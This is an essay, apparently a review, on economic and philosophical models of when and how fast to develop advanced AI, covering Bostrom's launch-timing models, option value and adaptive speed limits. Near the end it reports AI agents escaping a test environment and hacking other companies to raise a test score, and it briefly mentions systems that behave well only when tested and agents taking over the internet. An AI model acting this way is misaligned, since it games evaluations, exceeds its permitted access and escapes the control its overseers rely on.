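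The argument is weakened less when countries ignore the benefits of their safety spending abroad than when they fear conquest. Suppose the world consists of five equal countries, each of which chooses its own safety spending and counts only the benefit to its own people. With the simulation's values, the long-run hazard rate at any level of technology is about 3.6 times as high as under a single planner, but it still falls as the countries get richer. In an arms race, a country may instead spend its new wealth on whatever its rival is building, so growth could make both countries less safe.

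Wealth might still end a race eventually. In a student draft, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) adds a second team to Jones's model and finds that the teams stop racing once they are rich enough. In one example, the planner stops after 40 years, when the chance of survival has fallen to 67%, while the teams stop after 139 years, when it has fallen to 25%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are common. Governments had seen a dangerous coronavirus, SARS, and still did not prepare well enough to stop Covid-19.

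### How much of the danger already exists?

The argument against standing still is weaker if most of the danger comes from AI that nobody has built yet. Ord has estimated about a 19% chance that human activity will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. A reader of the 2019 draft suggested that if growth stopped now, the risk over the century would fall to between 0.3% and 4%, mainly because nobody would build the most dangerous AI. Trammell replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies that will arrive later in the century. If the present risk is, say, 1% a century, Trammell would guess that most of it comes from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, so stopping research might only reduce it to 0.8%.

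These positions are compatible, and together they make standing still look fairly safe for a long time. At 0.8% a century, a frozen world would take about 2,600 years to build up the risk that Ord expects from the next 100 years of progress. At the simulation's rate of 0.1% a year, it would take about 210 years. The frozen world would never become safe, which matters a great deal for a permanent stop but much less for a two-year pause. At 0.1% a year, a two-year pause adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If building an advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the pause improves the chance of survival if it lowers that risk below about 9.8%.

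Faster progress could lead people to take more precautions against transition risk. In the 2024 version, once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration raises total transition risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(η − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to safety spending. With the simulation's values, this threshold is 5, compared with 1 when nobody responds to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that the same safety spending can protect against many experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

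Gan uses the January 2026 version's accounting to show how much the risk depends on what people do with extra time. In the main scenario, half of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world and half from advancing to a stronger one. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching 18 months of development to 30 by limiting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. If safety research works as well as the scenario assumes, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, so it isn't evidence that the research would work. The risk added by waiting is more informative. The pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early models are much less dangerous than the later ones, while the safety research done during it removes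 about 0.89.

An early pause in Gan's scenario lowers the risk by about five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the company moves faster through the most dangerous levels of capability. But this assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, as in the last column of the table, catching up after a pause could make a catastrophe more likely. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk even if transition risk is proportional to speed, because the company spends the extra time with a more dangerous model.

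### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for state risk applies when everything that affects risk speeds up together. In their counterexample, protective policies and tools improve as time passes, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of lasting survival. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

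AI development could easily be like this. A company can train a stronger model within months, while a legislature may take years to pass a law and rival governments may need longer to agree on inspections. AI might also bring some protection sooner, by speeding up vaccine research or making people richer. But that protection might not keep pace, which is a further reason to favour differential progress.

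Regulation would still be needed even if acceleration were perfectly balanced. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads rich societies to severely restrict dangerous technology sooner. They say explicitly that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of such technology. An AI company that cited them while opposing strict rules would be rejecting one of their main reasons for expecting growth to make people safer.

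## Risky surgery: Bostrom's case for reaching superintelligence soon

Trammell and Aschenbrenner measured the danger of standing still by the chance of a catastrophe. Disease and old age are a more certain danger to people alive today, and will kill nearly all of them within a century. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks how soon they should want superintelligence if it might either cure ageing or kill everyone.

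Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without surgery a small daily risk keeps adding up. Waiting could still make sense if a more skilful surgeon is on the way. Critics often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play stays healthy, unlike a heart patient who declines surgery. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, deliberately setting aside the fact that people who die one at a time of old age leave others behind.

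Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below 97%.

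When a reader on the forum LessWrong took the model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that this would be "highly misleading", because the model shows only which choice gives more expected years of life. The 97% figure also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, and to 44% with a pure time preference of 3% a year, even if people gain the full 1,400 years.

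Another reader doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by a few hours. If one person in a hundred got it, the average would still rise at risks of up to 25%, but the other 99 would have no reason to accept any risk. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who would benefit most.

### How long to wait for a safer operation

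In the second model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and p the current risk that a launch kills everyone. Safety work reduces p at a rate of λ a year.

People who survive a successful launch can expect 1/m₁ more years. During a year of waiting, a share m₀ of the population dies, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of those years, so waiting costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁. Safety work lowers the risk by λp, which is worth λp/m₁, and people also get to live through the year itself, which is worth 1. The gains equal the cost when

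p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ).

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above this level. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and λ at 10%, the threshold is 19.4%, and a risk that starts at 50% falls to it in nine and a half years. Bostrom derives the same formula but defines 10% progress as a fall of exactly a tenth each year, which gives 18.6% and 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. By then about a fifth of the people alive today will have died, and the rest will face a risk of nearly one in five.

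The table shows how long Bostrom's model recommends waiting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short if safety research moves fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it moves very slowly, because the deaths during a delay outweigh the small gain in safety. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by less than about 2% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. The rate at which safety research reduces the risk matters most here, but any figure for it is a guess.

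Several readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. But it hardly affects the timing. If a successful launch made people immortal, the wait from 50% would only shorten from 9.4 years to 9.1.

The death rate before launch matters much more, and the model's figure looks too high. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population. The model assumes 2.5%, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people would die during the first decade of waiting than the model assumes. At 0.76%, the threshold falls to about 6% and the wait from 50% rises to 20 years. The death rate would increase as today's population aged, which might shorten the wait to 17 years or so, still nearly twice Bostrom's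 figure.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Pure time preference delays the launch if superintelligence only makes life longer. It shrinks the value of distant centuries, so people have less to gain by gambling the ordinary years they already expect. But if superintelligence also makes life better, impatient people would want the better life to start sooner. The table gives the wait in years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Some figures come from Bostrom's tables and the others follow from his formulas.

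| Pure time preference (ρ) | Life no better after launch | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Even the promise of an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at a 50% risk. With a ρ of 3%, people would wait 3.6 years, because waiting would improve their chance of getting that life.

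These calculations treat 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore adds a curvature parameter that makes each additional year of life count for less, similar to the η that economists use for consumption. With a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, and a life twice as good after launch, the wait at a ρ of 3% rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

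This is a mild aversion to risk. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of the rest of their life. The estimates also come from studies of ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how people would value a thousand extra years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom expects faster progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then run experiments on it and use it to help with their work. The easiest improvements would come first. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the initial risk is 50%.

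| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 21% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| After that | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

The best policy in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after the system exists and then launch at a risk of 15%. Waiting longer would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the additional deaths and delay. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

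The case for slowing down near the end is stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand. If developers in the same scenario could build the system immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for about four years and launch 2.2 years earlier than otherwise. The risk at launch would be about 20% instead of 15%, because they would have skipped five years of earlier safety work. About 5% of people would die during those 2.2 years at the model's death rate, roughly equal to the extra risk, but fewer than 2% would die at the real rate. Hurrying might still appeal to someone eager for the better life to begin, but it would probably lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevented.

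The best length of pause also depends on what happens to the death rate in the meantime. Systems just short of superintelligence might help terrorists make bioweapons or provoke a war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. A treatment for ageing would be a reason to lengthen it. If the treatment cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause in the scenario above would grow from 1.3 years to about six. A reader criticised Bostrom for never estimating how likely such a treatment is, though he admits it could change the answer this much. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

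Testing could make the pause more useful. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some others, it shortens the pause because a run of passes shows that further delay isn't worthwhile.

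Bostrom assumes in his model that passing a test is genuine evidence of safety. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass too often, and each pass would give its developers unwarranted confidence. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. He also warns that attempts to pause can backfire, and that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves.

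### The old, the young and the worst off

People of different ages would want different launch dates, which an average death rate obscures. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and that people care only about how long they live. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would want to launch after about three years, at a risk of 36%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so until they start to age, they lose almost nothing by waiting. With typical death rates for a rich country, they would do best to wait until their late forties, when the risk would be below 3%.

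People in poor health or poverty also have reasons to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom concludes that applying this view would usually make the best launch date earlier. He notes that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait.

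It is less clear whether old people count as worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already lived many more. Bostrom rejects counting those past years against them. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without medicine, when there is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. The child's claim does not seem stronger just because he or she has lived for less time.

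He also doubts that life is like a cup that is full at about 70, after which extra years add little. People may believe this because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

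Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives the right answer in the medicine example, since both patients would otherwise die at 30. But he ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence. If we look instead at how lives actually turn out, the worst-off people are the children who die in a failed launch. Those who die because of waiting are mostly people who have already lived 60 or 80 years. A prioritarian who cares about outcomes could therefore favour a later launch, even without believing that anyone ever has enough life.

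Family ties might soften the conflict. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. He also suggests that a delay could become permanent if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

### What happens when future people count

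In 2003, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his 2026 model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months at the point where it becomes best to launch. The figures differ because the earlier calculation includes everyone who might live over the course of a billion years, while the later one includes only people who will mostly be dead within decades unless the technology saves them.

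Bostrom already thought in 2003 that a person-affecting view gave strong reasons for speed, so he has not simply changed his mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, lists the same point. But he had not worked out the case in such detail before, and the mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that he chose to do so now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper's statement that it considers only existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while policymakers acted on them.

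On LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers sometimes have to examine such parts one at a time. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but a weaker defence of the paper's conclusion, where he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count.

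The timing formula can also represent an impersonal view if yearly chances of human extinction replace the death rates. Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year before a successful launch, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and close to zero afterwards. The threshold then falls from 19% to about 1%, and the wait when starting from a 50% risk rises from nine years to 38. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) made this kind of comparison earlier and found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks.

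Even a modest concern for future people makes the best wait before launch much longer. A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. This looks like a very good trade-off for anyone who cares at all about what happens after their death.

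Readers disagreed about how much people do care. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. That horror is hard to explain on a strict person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely. But this shows only that governments give future people less weight than present ones, which is very different from giving them none.

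### Consent to the operation

A heart patient can refuse risky surgery, but launching superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone. Haggstrom thinks that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, but that nobody should launch without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, as it can help a patient, but does not settle who ought to decide.

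Bostrom's comparison with surgery is persuasive partly because we imagine a patient who has agreed to the risk. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be acting wrongly even if the operation raised the patient's life expectancy. Supporters of faster development can reply that dying people have not consented to a delay either. But many people think killing someone requires a much stronger justification than failing to save them, and Nozick's view of rights gives one reason to agree.

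Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He guesses that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. Still, many people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, so a model that counts only each person's own years will overstate the risk they would accept.

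One LessWrong reader imagined killing 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance of extinction, and the survivors could at least rebuild, yet almost everyone would call the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat such a lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, and that its outcomes would be extremely unequal. If so, we cannot judge whether a launch is permissible by life expectancy alone. Some of those reasons may also apply to a company that knowingly launches a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because the company would be imposing that risk on people, not merely allowing progress.

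## Learning before scaling up: the case for a speed limit

In Bostrom's models, people wait because safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody can reduce the danger, as long as people find out in the meantime whether it is real. Arrow and Fisher made this argument about building on wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer can flood a valley for a reservoir but can't restore what was there. Building now therefore gives up the chance to act on anything people later learn about the valley's worth. That chance has what economists call quasi-option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

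### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it yields 10 per period, and a 20% chance of being bad, in which case it yields −30. Nobody can withdraw it after deploying it. On average it yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period.

| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 2 | 2 | 4 |
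| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, and time alone reveals the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Run a trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Deploying now passes the usual cost-benefit test, because it is worth 4 and never deploying is worth 0. But if time will reveal the truth, waiting is worth 8. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows how to divide up that value. Starting in the second period would be worth 2 even without new information, and learning adds the other 6, which is the quasi-option value. This 6 is the expected loss avoided, a 20% chance of losing 30.

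This result depends on deployment being irreversible. If people could withdraw a bad technology after one period, deploying now would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, and waiting would only waste a period.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't fully settle whether a technology is bad. If the technology would last two periods, waiting for one is as good as deploying now if the wait has a one-in-three chance of exposing a bad technology. If the technology would last ten periods, a chance of about 4% would be enough, because losing one period matters less and a mistake lasts longer.

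The trial does nearly as well as waiting until the truth is known, and it doesn't depend on information arriving with time. It earns a little if the technology is good, but leaves society with a permanent loss of 3 per period if it is bad. Arrow and Fisher originally considered an all-or-nothing choice. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop by degrees.

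### Why a faster technology might spread more slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that undermines democracy. In a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, and some sectors can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best plan is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others later, usually at an accelerating pace.

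In their numerical example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20%. It falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes can't switch back. The old technology grows at 2% a year. The new one should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

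A faster technology also does more damage to anyone who can't give it up. Suppose a sector is stuck with a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology. At the example's discount rate of 4%, the total loss is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, if it grows at 3.8%. The possible benefits grow just as much, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them.

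The faster technology starts to spread sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it pulls ahead of the old technology more quickly. But by year 40, under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, it is used in only about 30% of sectors, compared with 78% for the slower one.

The example depends on a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% and nothing else changed, the faster technology would reach every sector in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36, so the paradox would disappear. It also disappears if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in this case a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster. The paradox is a real possibility for very powerful technologies, but it does not hold in general.

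The case for regulation is less sensitive to the growth rate, because companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early at any of these rates. With the slower technology, a sector where the damage would be four times output should wait until about year 40, but a company that counted only half of that damage would adopt in year 29. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, might adopt early because it profits from disinformation that harms everyone else. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, which in this model lets low-damage sectors choose when to adopt and bars the others from adopting until a set date.

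### What if people learn only by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this by arguing that many misuses become apparent before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of exposing a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

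This assumption greatly changes the results of the two-period example. Waiting provides no information and is worth 2. A trial at one-tenth scale has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a bad technology, so it is worth about 2.7 instead of 7.6. The best first step is to deploy at two-thirds of full scale, which is worth about 4.7. If people could also withdraw the technology, they should deploy it fully at once, and this would remain worthwhile until the chance of harm reached 40%.

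Learning by doing can justify starting even when the expected payoff is negative. At a 27% chance of harm, the technology loses 0.8 a period on average, so it would not be worth using without the prospect of learning. In Gans's model it is still worth deploying at about 45% of full scale, even if nobody can reverse that step, because a first period without harm would make full use worth the risk.

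Gans finds that the prospect of learning is a reason to go more slowly when people can't reverse adoption and already expect the technology to be good on balance. *Economic Policy*, the journal that published the paper, therefore goes too far in its summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, when it says that learning by doing turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

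The type of harm determines which kind of learning is more realistic. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. The tests reveal much less about how people will adapt. Gans's example is AI in schools, which might discourage students at first but later give each one a personal tutor.

Use doesn't always expose harm quickly either. In an article for Business & Finance, Gans mentions Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. People had used Freon for more than 40 years before chemists worked out in 1974 that such gases could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists relied on laboratory data and calculation and had not observed the damage.

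### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In each period a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator about the dangers, and possibly much more. It is also more eager to proceed than society is, because it keeps a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm.

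An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date. The company can choose any scale up to the maximum without paying tax, but it may not exceed it. The maximum never falls, and how quickly it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the maximum at the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

Their first theorem is that no other policy, including taxes, subsidies and caps of any shape, gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the company might know and however keen it is. To see why, suppose that in the two-period example time alone reveals nothing, but a one-tenth trial reveals whether the technology is good. The regulator would allow the trial, then permit full deployment only if the technology proved good. If the company knows no more than the regulator, society gets 7.6, and no policy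 could do better.

If the company secretly knows from the start whether the technology is bad, society does better under the same limit. The expected value rises to 8.8, because a company that knows the technology is bad will stay out and spare society the losses from the trial. Any news bad enough to make an overeager company hold back would make society want to hold back too, so the company's private knowledge can only help. Society still loses something under the limit, because it would get 16 if the regulator also knew the truth.

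An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains what can go wrong without a hard cap. Suppose a company bears only half of the harm from its technology, and so would stop only if it put the chance that the technology is bad above 40%, while society would want to stop above 25%. If the harm is rare and extreme, like an engineered pandemic, a long quiet period might leave the company's estimate at 35%, and it would keep scaling up on what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A tax on each step may not prevent this, and in the worst case society's losses have no limit.

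Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also find that taxes on harm are not enough, because the regulator can't see what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

Other policies can offer the same guarantee as a plain speed limit, such as the same limit with a bonus for companies that reach it. But the bonus might tempt a company that has discovered a danger to carry on for the money, so the regulator would later want to cancel it. In the second theorem of *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, then of the policies with the best guarantee, the plain speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. The regulator therefore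 doesn't need to make a binding promise to keep it. The proof assumes a regulator that always acts for society, so it doesn't cover one swayed by lobbying or fear of a foreign rival.

### What the speed limit takes for granted

To enforce a limit on scale, a regulator has to measure scale. For AI, that might mean measuring the number of users, computing power or the system's abilities. These don't always rise together, since better algorithms can make a system more capable without any new chips. Gan lists what regulators would need to observe under different rules. To enforce a full pause, they would have to confirm that no computing power goes into training or improving models. To make a company's researchers use older models, they would have to know which model the researchers are using. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them.

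The guarantee also requires harm to grow smoothly with scale, so that a small step can do only a little damage. Suppose that even a one-tenth trial of a bad technology causes the full loss of 30 in both periods. The trial is then worth −3.2, which is worse than doing nothing and much worse than deploying fully. Mirror bacteria might be like this, because a single escape could cause the full harm. An AI system might also be like this if it can escape human control once it passes a certain level of ability. For such technologies, people have to learn from safer substitutes, such as isolated mirror proteins or weaker models.

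In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their own account of weak optimism is a reason to be careful with that inference, because if the harm would be rare and extreme, a few years without it are poor evidence that it won't happen.

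Both of their papers assume that people can't reverse a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that once people have learned to build bombs, they will always know how. This is convincing about knowledge but less so about use, since an AI company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, although it can't recall one that others have downloaded. In the two-period example, deploying now would be better than waiting to learn the truth if the chance of being unable to withdraw the technology were less than one in three. Delay can be irreversible too, since a patient who dies while regulators study a drug will never benefit from it.

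Reducing the damage can be an alternative to learning about it. If better defences cut the loss from 30 to 5, deploying immediately would be worth 14, while waiting to learn the truth would still be worth 8. But those defences may take time to build. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe as people develop protection, so a speed limit allows time to build defences as well as to learn.

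### The same scale with a different history

Comparing target levels is a poor way to choose between these policies. In the two-period example, a permanent cap at one-tenth scale is worth 0.4, and immediate full deployment is worth 4. The trial is worth 7.6, but it has no single target, because it leads to full deployment if the technology is good and stays at one-tenth scale if it is bad. When the technology is good, the trial and immediate deployment end at the same scale. To compare the policies, a regulator has to consider the scale each would lead to after each possible piece of news.

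History matters even more when harm is slow to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study catastrophes that people may already have set off without knowing it. They call the chance that this has happened the "legacy of the past". For example, warming might already have doomed the Greenland ice sheet.

Suppose reaching the present scale of some technology had a 20% chance of triggering a catastrophe, which would then take ten years to arrive on average. If a country jumped to that scale 20 years ago and nothing has happened, the chance that a catastrophe is on its way has fallen to about 3%. If it jumped there last year, the chance is still about 18%. Both countries would pass a test based only on their current scale.

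They may also need different policies. If cutting back would limit the damage, the country that expanded last year may do best to cut back sharply, wait as each year without a catastrophe makes one less likely, and then expand again, perhaps beyond its present scale. If cutting back would achieve little, Liski and Salanié find that a higher chance of catastrophe is a reason to expand more, to enjoy the benefits while they last. This fatalistic conclusion follows from their assumptions, but acting on it would be dangerous for a government that had underestimated how much cutting back would help.

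Regulators need records of how a technology reached its present scale. Guillouet and Martimort (2024) study a similar problem in *Acting in the Darkness* and find that decision-makers who can observe past actions can follow the best path, because they can work out how likely a catastrophe has become.

These models add up the gains and losses of each period, much as Ord does, so the case for a speed limit doesn't depend on path-sensitive value. The past matters only as evidence about the future. Parfit thought Egyptology was irrelevant to whether we should have children, but he could still have wanted to know when a dangerous technology reached its present scale, because that is evidence about its future risks.

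## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

Koh and Sanguanmoo left open who should set a speed limit for AI and how anyone would monitor it. In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help with both problems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this effort as a precaution in case slowing down became necessary.

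A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had hacked into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused model training after the break-in and later said that companies might have to pace AI so that society could adapt. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also endorsed the employees' letter, but spoke of a need to slow down "at some point in the future".

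### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. In September, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He still thinks the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more capable and can misbehave, and he thinks one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

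That argument doesn't establish when to slow down, since researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models. Amodei's other reasons are more urgent. He writes that AI has been speeding up AI development since about the summer of 2026. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

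His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself by making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

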